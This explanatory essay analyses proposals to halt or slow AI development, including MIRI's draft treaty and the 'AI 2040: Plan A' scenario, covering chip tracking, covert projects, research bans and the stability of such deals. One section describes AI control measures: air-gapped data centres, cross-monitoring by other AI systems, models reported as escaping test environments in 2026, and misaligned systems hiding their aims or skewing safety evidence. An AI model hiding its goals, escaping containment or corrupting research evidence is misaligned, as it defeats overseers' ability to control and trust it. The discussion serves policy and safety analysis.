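By Epoch AI's figure, after four years someone with 16 H100s could match a 10^26 model with a week of training. The draft treaty doesn't require anyone to declare a cluster of that size. The drafters foresaw this and would let the coalition lower its limits, but each reduction would bring more and smaller computers under inspection. They concede that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

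### What would change the pace during a halt

The formula assumes that methods improve at a steady rate whether or not the leader keeps building. Some evidence suggests they would improve more slowly in a halt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that much of the measured progress came from a few innovations that help large training runs more than small ones. The biggest, the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale. If later improvements follow this pattern, a small covert project would benefit less than a large company, and h would be longer for the project than for the industry. Epoch AI finds the argument suggestive but notes that the experiments used far smaller models than large companies train.

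A covert project could catch up sooner through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an older model's abilities with 3% of the computing power. A covert project could do the same with the frozen models if it could query them freely, and the draft treaty allows people to keep using existing models. A developer that kept its best model private would deny the project this shortcut, so withholding release protects a frozen frontier more than it protects the model's weights.

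Sudden breakthroughs are another danger. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors have time to lower the limits when progress is gradual, but a new method could make the limits obsolete before anyone noticed.

Catching up is not a catastrophe in itself, because the project has only reached the level where the leader stopped, and the leader has had years to study systems at that level. The danger depends on what the project does next. A developer without rivals would be best placed to respond, if it knew the project existed. But if the frozen models can already do AI research, the project will have models that can do it too as soon as it catches up, and it may continue past the leader's level.

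A long wait therefore depends on slowing research. With Carlsmith's death rate, the simplified version of Bostrom's model gave a wait of about 11 years, even with fairly fast safety research. For a project with 1% of the leader's computing power to stay behind that long, h would have to be about 20 months, so progress would have to be less than half as fast as Ho and colleagues measured.

### Why research is harder to police than chips

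The draft treaty would ban research that makes general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also ban research on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Its authors call restricting research controversial and "normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative, because research advances could still lead to superintelligence if only computing power were limited.

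They propose that governments keep track of the people who could do this work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, follow where they worked, and place auditors in organisations whose work came close to banned research. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum. They also mention paying people to do other work, as an international centre did from 1994 for former Soviet weapons scientists. If a declared training run used a method that was not on the approved list, inspectors could infer that someone had probably been doing forbidden research.

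These measures work best when research needs many people, but a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. Barnett adds that tracking human researchers will achieve much less once AI systems can do the research themselves. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because a published method can't be made secret again.

The history of biological weapons shows how a ban on research can fail. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of germs and toxins for anything other than protective or peaceful purposes, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then expanded its weapons programme and hid the work within Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and other medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and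 Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and still stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years. Much of its work was hard to identify as a violation because vaccine makers and weapons makers grow the same germs. AI research has the same ambiguity, since a technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one, and an AI project could be far smaller. Violations of the MIRI draft might be easier to detect, though, because it would give its members a right to inspect, which the Biological Weapons Convention did not. The Soviet case also supports the emphasis on whistleblowers,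 since a defector revealed what satellites had not.

### When proof gives away the method

Inspections would themselves leak information. To get approval for a medium-sized training run, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data. The inspectors could not take copies away, but they could remember what they had read, and the technical body would pass what it learned to the American and Chinese governments. A country might hide an improvement for fear that its rival would copy it, even if it did not intend to break the treaty.

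The same difficulty arises at the end of the halt. If the halt is to end once there is a consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work, many scientists have to examine those methods and the systems they were tried on. But an alignment method may also show how to build a more capable AI. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that, to improve safety, finds a way to get the same abilities from a smaller opaque model. Anyone who applied that method to the largest models would get a much more powerful system. They want the laboratory to vet its research carefully before sharing it, even with member states.

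A developer without rivals could thus help a covert project catch up if it published its evidence, but if it kept the evidence secret, the public would have to trust the developer or a handful of cleared experts. METR had a milder version of this problem at Anthropic, where it could state its conclusions but not publish much of the evidence. As a compromise, the draft treaty would have officials test models inside secure facilities and publish summaries. Those summaries may be enough to show that a model failed a test, but they are a weak basis for broad scientific agreement that a superintelligence would be safe.

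### Waiting for smarter people

The treaty would create time for alignment research but does not settle who should do it. Carlsmith would have AI systems do much of it. Scher and colleagues think this might work if the field were far more cautious than it is today, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems might be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. A developer also might not be able to tell whether a misaligned system was doing honest research.

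Yudkowsky and Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a worldwide halt, would use the halt to make people more intelligent. They hope that people much smarter than today's best researchers could solve alignment and, just as important, recognise when a proposed solution would fail. An enhanced person would also start with human feelings and motives, which nobody knows how to build into an AI.

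Carlsmith doubts that human intelligence can be enhanced soon enough, since he expects most versions of this to take more than a decade. One version would use genetics to have more intelligent children, who would need 20 years or more to grow up and train as researchers. Editing their genes would also break the restraint that biologists have observed since 2015, which is conditional on broad societal consensus. That consensus would be harder to reach for intelligence than for a fatal disease. Enhancing adults would be faster, but doctors have no proven way to raise a healthy adult's intelligence by nearly enough.

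The long wait exposes the plan to every other weakness of a halt. If the wait lasts 25 years and a covert project has 1% of the leader's computing power, h would have to be almost four years to keep the project behind, so research would have to slow to less than a fifth of the pace Ho and colleagues found. The plan also has an alignment problem. Enhanced people could disagree with one another, serve the government that paid for them or decide to build superintelligence early, although societies have long experience of restraining clever people.

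Using existing AI systems would be quicker. If the frozen models are capable enough to help with alignment but not to escape control, the developer can start at once. MIRI and Carlsmith disagree mainly about whether models can be in that range and whether a developer could know that they were. A developer could also do both, starting with AI help while a slower enhancement programme continued.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and public opinion

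Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement. In October 2025 Aguirre's Future of Life Institute published a short *Statement on Superintelligence* to show that ordinary people might supply that will. Scher and colleagues note that tens of thousands of people signed the statement. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

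The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports it. It doesn't explain how to measure either condition. Scientific consensus is easier to measure, because pollsters can survey researchers. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A future survey could show whether that share had fallen to a few per cent, although researchers who had not built stronger systems for years might have little new evidence to change their minds.

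The demand for public support raises the question of which public. The treaty leaves the decision to the Executive Council, whose first members would be an elected American government and a Chinese government that does not face competitive elections. Citizens of other countries would have no vote in the decision, though a mistake could kill them too. Most people could also want to go ahead before the scientists agreed, so it matters that the statement requires both scientific agreement and public support.

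The Future of Life Institute also published a survey of 2,000 American adults that month. Of those surveyed, 64% said superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, but biased wording alone would not easily explain so large a gap.

The survey is much weaker evidence that people would tolerate a long halt, because it didn't mention the drawbacks of waiting for proof of safety. A pollster could ask whether people would still wait if the proof took 20 years and a relative had an illness that a stronger AI might cure. The 64% also combines people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe with people who never want it, and these groups would disagree when a developer claimed to have met the condition for ending the halt.

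Barnett expects what people give up through restraint to become more visible as they come to depend on AI at work and in their personal lives. Investors will have paid for data centres expecting better models, and AI companies will have more money for lobbying and more persuasive AI systems. He thinks job losses and misuse could push opinion the other way. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips and building the means of inspection now, while the cost is small, even if they never decide to call a halt. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep the AI they already use, which is practical because voters would have to give up much less than under a treaty that took it away.

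## "AI 2040: Plan A", a ten-year slowdown worked out in detail

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superintelligence leads to human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes what the group thinks should happen instead. Under the plan, the world would keep building more capable AI, but slowly and transparently, and use it to work on alignment. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would freeze AI at about the level it has already reached.

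The group doesn't expect governments to follow the plan. It recommends the policies and predicts what would happen if governments adopted them. It wrote a story because it thinks most AI policies fall apart when someone tries to write out, step by step, how they would succeed. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, wrote that nobody had publicly worked through a competing plan in nearly as much depth, and he hopes others will. The detail makes mistakes easier to find but doesn't make the story more likely, since every added step could go differently.

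### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. Otherwise, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's launch post of July 9, 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the agreement works. Scott Alexander, who wrote it, contributed to both scenarios but speaks only for himself.

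The two governments take joint control of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records, much as MIRI's draft treaty proposes. Each country moves its chips to data centres that the other's inspectors can visit. The group estimates that the governments would find about 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors, puts the initial cost below $10 billion in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in late July.

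Companies then train better models in these data centres, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. The countries stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI systems reach the level of the best human experts. Millions to billions of these systems then work on alignment and many other problems. People build superintelligence only after they have become certain enough of the result, around 2040, to give aligned AI control over such things as nuclear weapons, so that no leader can launch them on a whim.

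The year 2040 is part of the scenario, not a deadline. If alignment remains unsolved, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely. Alexander would be even more willing to wait after the handover. If the aligned AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, he would give them that time, because they would already be guarding against the human dangers that make waiting risky.

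### Greenblatt's plans, ordered by time

The name "Plan A" comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also worked on the scenario. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) orders possible strategies by how much political will they need. Developers have less time for safety work when there is less political will.

| Plan | Who makes the time | Time for safety work |
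|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | 10 years |
| B | The American government, by securing a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, by using up its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Little or none |

Plans B and C both use a lead over competitors to slow down, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. Anthropic's scaling policy, which requires a delay only while the company is ahead, is roughly a Plan C. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would fit Plan B. The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A because it doubts that any company will have much of a lead or slow down on its own to reduce the risk. It also considers a Plan S, under which everyone stops. Only Plans A and S remove the deadline that competitors set.

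Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as saying that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

### Why keep building

One of the scenario's authors argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than the safety work done during it. A five-year slowdown could reduce the risk more than a ten-year one if researchers had better AI systems to help them, studied the right kind of AI and were able to use safer methods.

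Kokotajlo guesses that solving alignment could take hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed. AI systems that think 100 times as fast as people could do 1,000 years of thinking in ten years. The real gain would be smaller, because experiments on large models need chips and time however fast the researcher thinks. He doubts that people alone could solve the problem in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion fast, honest AI researchers of human ability could do it in a few years.

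Research done too early may also prove useless. If developers had paused before Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, safety researchers would have spent the pause studying designs the field was about to abandon. Like Amodei, the author therefore sees little value in a very early pause and, like Bostrom, thinks it can do harm.

Spare computing power can offset the alignment tax. Suppose one kind of model reasons in writing that people can check, while another reasons only in internal numbers that nobody can read but needs fewer chips to reach the same ability. In a race, a developer that chose the readable kind would fall behind. Under the deal, both countries could ban the unreadable kind and use extra chips to make up the difference.

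Plan A would expand computing power and slow the improvement of methods, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would cap both. Plan A treats the two differently because guards and inspectors can protect chips, but methods can leak to a covert project.

The same author puts the chance of a great future at 95% if a ten-year slowdown follows the scenario, 50% if a crude ten-year slowdown caps computing power without exempting safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are personal judgements, and they imply that going from a crude slowdown to a well-run one adds more (45 points) than going from no slowdown to a crude one (30 points).

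The 95% figure also depends on the slowdown lasting. If half of such deals broke down and each breakdown returned the chance to 20%, the overall chance would be about 58%. Kokotajlo is less optimistic even about Plan A itself. He puts the chance of total catastrophe under it at about 15%, but supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### Keeping expert-level AI under control

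Researchers would have to use these AI systems before knowing whether the systems were aligned. The plan therefore relies on what safety researchers call control, which means preventing even a misaligned system from doing serious damage. Alexander describes data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Guards check everyone for storage devices on the way in and out. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor each model and report suspicious behaviour to people, and testers keep trying to break the security.

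In 2026, models escaped from test environments that companies had built in a hurry. The Plan A countries would have more time, but they would be guarding far more capable models, which would also be doing most of the world's office work. A model that advises hospitals and ministries can influence outside events without copying its weights anywhere.

Kokotajlo's main worry is a misaligned system that hides its aims until it no longer has to. Control is supposed to limit what such a system can do while researchers study it. Control would not work against a superintelligence, as Alexander says, so the ceiling has to stay in place until alignment is solved.

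### Prosperity during the wait

Plan A gives voters many of AI's cures and much of its wealth during the slowdown, an unusual answer to the objection that they won't wait while these seem within reach. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and countries agree to cap growth at one doubling a year. Every American citizen receives a yearly payment tied to the amount of computing power, which starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Alexander expects a cure for cancer by 2035.

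If this is even roughly right, most people would have little reason to demand superintelligence sooner. Bostrom's case for haste would also weaken, because fewer people would die during the wait.

But prosperity causes new problems. Only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and Kokotajlo warns that governments may care less about citizens whose work they no longer need. He expects the social changes to be "bewildering and scary", though possibly good. The countries must also agree on how fast each economy may grow. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, the American economy would be nine times larger after ten years. China would be unlikely to keep to an agreement that left it so far behind.

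### How long such a deal might last

Another of the scenario's authors estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down, or getting significantly worse, in its first ten years. If the risk is the same every year, a yearly chance *q* must satisfy

(1 − q)^10 = 0.5

which gives a *q* of about 6.7%. The deal then has an 81% chance of surviving three years, 71% of surviving five and 25% of surviving twenty. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to wait for smarter people could take 25 years, and a deal with this breakdown rate would last that long only 18% of the time.

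The real risk probably changes from year to year. A new deal may be fragile until inspectors have shown they can catch cheating, and an old one may come under strain when a new president takes office or the next step looks especially tempting.

Arms control offers two precedents. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid tensions over the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names two main obstacles to extending it, the war and American worries about China's growing arsenal. The war was a separate dispute and China had never signed the treaty, so neither obstacle was a complaint about the limits themselves. An AI deal between two countries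 could fail in the same way, over Taiwan or because of a third country's project. The United States left the other agreement, the nuclear deal with Iran, after barely two years. Two examples cannot confirm a 50% estimate, but they don't suggest it is too pessimistic.

The risk of breakdown could make the best wait much shorter. In the example where the simplified version of Bostrom's model gave a best wait of about 11 years, adding the yearly risk of a breakdown that lost everything would cut it to about three. A breakdown would not really lose everything, so the best wait is somewhere between the two. A single developer with no rivals anywhere would avoid this risk, because it would have no partner to fall out with.

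### Hidden chips

Either country might also cheat. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a well-run Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. The author who gave the 95% estimate thinks an American project could probably do about as well. That author sees about a 20% chance that a covert project would overtake the official ones or come close enough to force them to act. On this view, breakdown is a larger danger than cheating, even though its consequences would be slightly less bad on average.

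The scenario has the equivalent of about 200 million H100 chips in the world at the start of 2029. Half a per cent of that is a million chips, at least ten times what Barnett thinks it takes to train a leading model in 2026. Plan A also keeps adding chips, so inspectors would have to account for a growing share of them. If a million hidden chips are dangerous, that share is 99.5% when there are 200 million chips and 99.95% when there are two billion. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this problem because it would not let computing power for training grow.

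At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues measured, a project with 0.5% of the leader's computing power would match a frozen frontier in about five years. Alexander reports that the group expects a covert project to need more than a decade before its AI could rapidly improve itself and give its owner a decisive advantage. A covert project would have few chips for experiments, and it could not copy the official projects' main source of progress, which would be adding chips. The longer estimate therefore depends on the deal slowing improvements in methods.

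### Data centres in Mongolia and Canada

Chips that accumulate during a slowdown create an overhang, which the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder". Kokotajlo thinks that if the deal failed after some years, the race could resume with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when it stopped. Progress would then be faster and harder to control than if nobody had slowed down.

The scenario's solution is for each country to build new data centres where it cannot defend them. The United States puts its new chips in Mongolia, next to China, and China puts its own in Canada. If the deal fails, each country can destroy its own chips before the other captures them. Each could also hold a switch that disables the other's chips. The group calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

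Location matters because sites far from the rival would be worth fighting over. One side might try to capture them, or both might leave them intact. If a site is next to the rival's territory, its owner's best choice is to destroy its own chips, so nobody has to fire a missile. Both countries would then fall back on a smaller agreed reserve, divided to match the balance of power before the deal. The reserve might include chips with a safer model built permanently into the hardware.

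Patell and Guest proposed a similar hostage to make American promises believable, but worried that a much richer country might no longer care about losing it. Plan A has the opposite problem, because by the late 2030s people's income and most of their medicine would depend on these chips, and destroying them would ruin both countries. That gives both countries a strong reason to keep the deal, but it also makes the threat to destroy them harder to believe if one side cheats a little.

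Another danger, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, is that a country might use its power to destroy chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might decide that it would come out ahead because its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does. It might also fear that an unstable American president would order the chips destroyed. In a nuclear standoff, each side can use radar to check whether missiles are on their way, but a warning about AI would come from a panel of experts who might disagree.

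The critic also points out that the plan contains no procedure for settling disputes before anyone resorts to destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries. Trade treaties have rules for disputes so that the outcome depends less on who is stronger. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure, and that even improvised bargaining over public facts would be better than secret racing. Presumably the same kind of bargaining would also decide whether AI was aligned well enough to end the pause, which is a poor way to answer a scientific question.

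### How much to publish

Under the main version of the plan, companies would publish their training code and methods, though not model weights or some of their data. Everyone could then check what the others were doing. Independent researchers could test safety claims, and regulators would not have to rely on a few experts with clearance. But publication would also help covert projects.

The author who gave the 95% estimate compared this with two more secretive arrangements. The estimates assume that half of future progress comes from methods and data and half from the computing power used to train the weights.

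| Arrangement | Methods and data that leak | Weights that leak | Progress covert projects can use | Safety information the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish code and methods | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors publish edited reports | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors send out only a yes or no | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | None |

The table labels its figures for methods and data as the share *protected*, but its totals are correct only if those figures are the share that leaks. For example, half of 67% plus half of 10% is 38.5%.

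If these guesses are right, going from the most secretive arrangement to the most open one gives covert projects about five times as much usable progress, but it also gives the public nearly all the information it needs to judge whether AI is safe. The author would accept several fewer years of slowdown to get better decisions about safety.

A reader of the plan argued against full openness because a government can publish information later but cannot take it back once published. Smyth had made a similar argument against the hydrogen bomb. When nobody is sure which policy is right, the reader's argument is a good reason to begin with the auditors' edited reports.

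Openness also reduces what a company gains by inventing a better method, because competitors can copy it immediately. This helps to slow progress, but it also reduces what companies gain from safety research, so the plan would subsidise that research heavily.

### Who would hold the power

The simplest way to imagine a developer without rivals is as the only developer, a situation the AI Futures Project considers nearly as frightening as misalignment. If one company aligned a superintelligence before anyone else, a few people, or even one, would control the world's only army of superintelligent AI for some months. Some of the things they could do with it would amount to taking over the world.

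In interview highlights published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A president cannot use nuclear missiles to become dictator of his own country, because they are useless in domestic politics, whereas a superintelligence would be good at that too. A developer that waited, solved alignment and then launched might save humanity from losing control of AI but then rule over people itself, since aligning an AI with its developer's intentions doesn't make those intentions good.

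Plan A is meant to end the race while keeping the competitors. Because companies share their methods, dozens of them in many countries catch up with the leaders, and no company or government has a much stronger AI than everyone else. Each country regulates its own companies. Kokotajlo compares published training details to the ingredient label on food, since people could see what values a company had put into its model and choose another model.

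A commenter on the critique argued that every plan of this kind has a version that is identical except that the people running it also keep the power, and that governments would always prefer that version. The critic offers privacy as an example. Inspectors would need physical access to almost all the computers that run AI, and in the scenario businesses and politicians use AI for nearly everything. The plan promises not to keep records of some people's conversations, but by the critic's account it fully guarantees this on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run with no such guarantee. The rest of the plan would still work if a government quietly broke its promise.

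Kokotajlo answered that several governments, some of them democracies, are much less dangerous than one dictator, and that surveillance would probably be worse in a race. He would accept more private use of AI and thinks the plan could still work without its ban on new downloadable models. His case for the plan is persuasive when the alternative is a race but less so when it is Plan S, and he conceded that a full stop might be better at preventing the concentration of power.

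A reader of the launch post asked why an American government that feared the AI companies would not take them over. It could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president wide powers over industry, and candidates competing to sound tough would be tempted to promise to do so. A takeover would leave Plan A's inspections in place but remove many of the competitors that are supposed to keep power spread out.

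### Would anyone sign?

The scenario assumes that America makes only good decisions while other countries behave as they normally would. Even so, *AI 2040: Plan A* puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at only 5% to 20%. In September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts expected no agreement on a slowdown. Forlini wrote that both leaders seemed uninterested in the idea and perhaps even hostile to it. Amodei thinks the United States should pause only if China does too. In December he called the chances of a global pause "very low" but said "we should try", according to *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (International Business Times, 2026).

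The AI Futures Project expects China to sign because China is behind and would prefer a tie to a defeat. The critic doubts that Chinese leaders see themselves as losing. American models may be about eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, electric cars, electricity generation and industrial robots. Kokotajlo granted that a confident China would have less reason to sign, but said the United States would then have more.

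He has also changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers learn much of what they know from American ones, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, the leading country can hold back for longer than its lead suggests, but only if its rival cannot easily replace what it had been copying.

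Kokotajlo's preferred model for cooperation is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. The two governments had been hostile and did not trust each other, and Soviet agents were spying on the atomic bomb project, but their staffs planned the war together week by week. However, both countries were already fighting Germany, and as of 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing sees AI as an enemy in that sense.

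Some readers doubted that AI would ever justify such a drastic deal. Alexander concedes that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything". One sceptical commenter promised to support international agreements if AI pushed economic growth above 10% a year or unemployment above 20%. Setting such thresholds in advance is sensible, but by the time growth reached 10%, the race might be nearly over.

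### The case for stopping altogether

Other critics think Plan A builds too much. They believe most of the benefit comes from slowing down, so there is no need to push on to expert-level AI. Still others point out that the plan does little to stop researchers from discovering a new kind of AI that needs few chips, and that inspecting large data centres would not reveal one. The group answers that such leaps have been rare and that the deal wouldn't make them more common.

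The author who gave the 95% estimate prefers Plan A to a full stop mainly because a deal might break down. If it has an even chance of failing within ten years, researchers need to achieve as much as possible while it lasts, and expert-level AI would help. The author sympathizes with people who think alignment can never be solved, but suggests that even they might want to build somewhat better AI, because stronger evidence of misalignment could persuade governments to accept a firmer halt. MIRI's doubt about relying on AI systems to do research applies here too, because a misaligned system could influence the evidence.

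The choice between the two plans may depend on what would happen if each failed. If a full stop failed in 2036, developers would restart from models not much better than those of 2029 and would need time to reach expert-level AI. If Plan A failed that year, billions of expert-level AI systems would already exist, and superintelligence would be the next step. The failure of Plan A would leave the world safer than a failed stop only if the AI systems had already made enough progress on alignment, or if both countries actually destroyed the chips in Mongolia and Canada.
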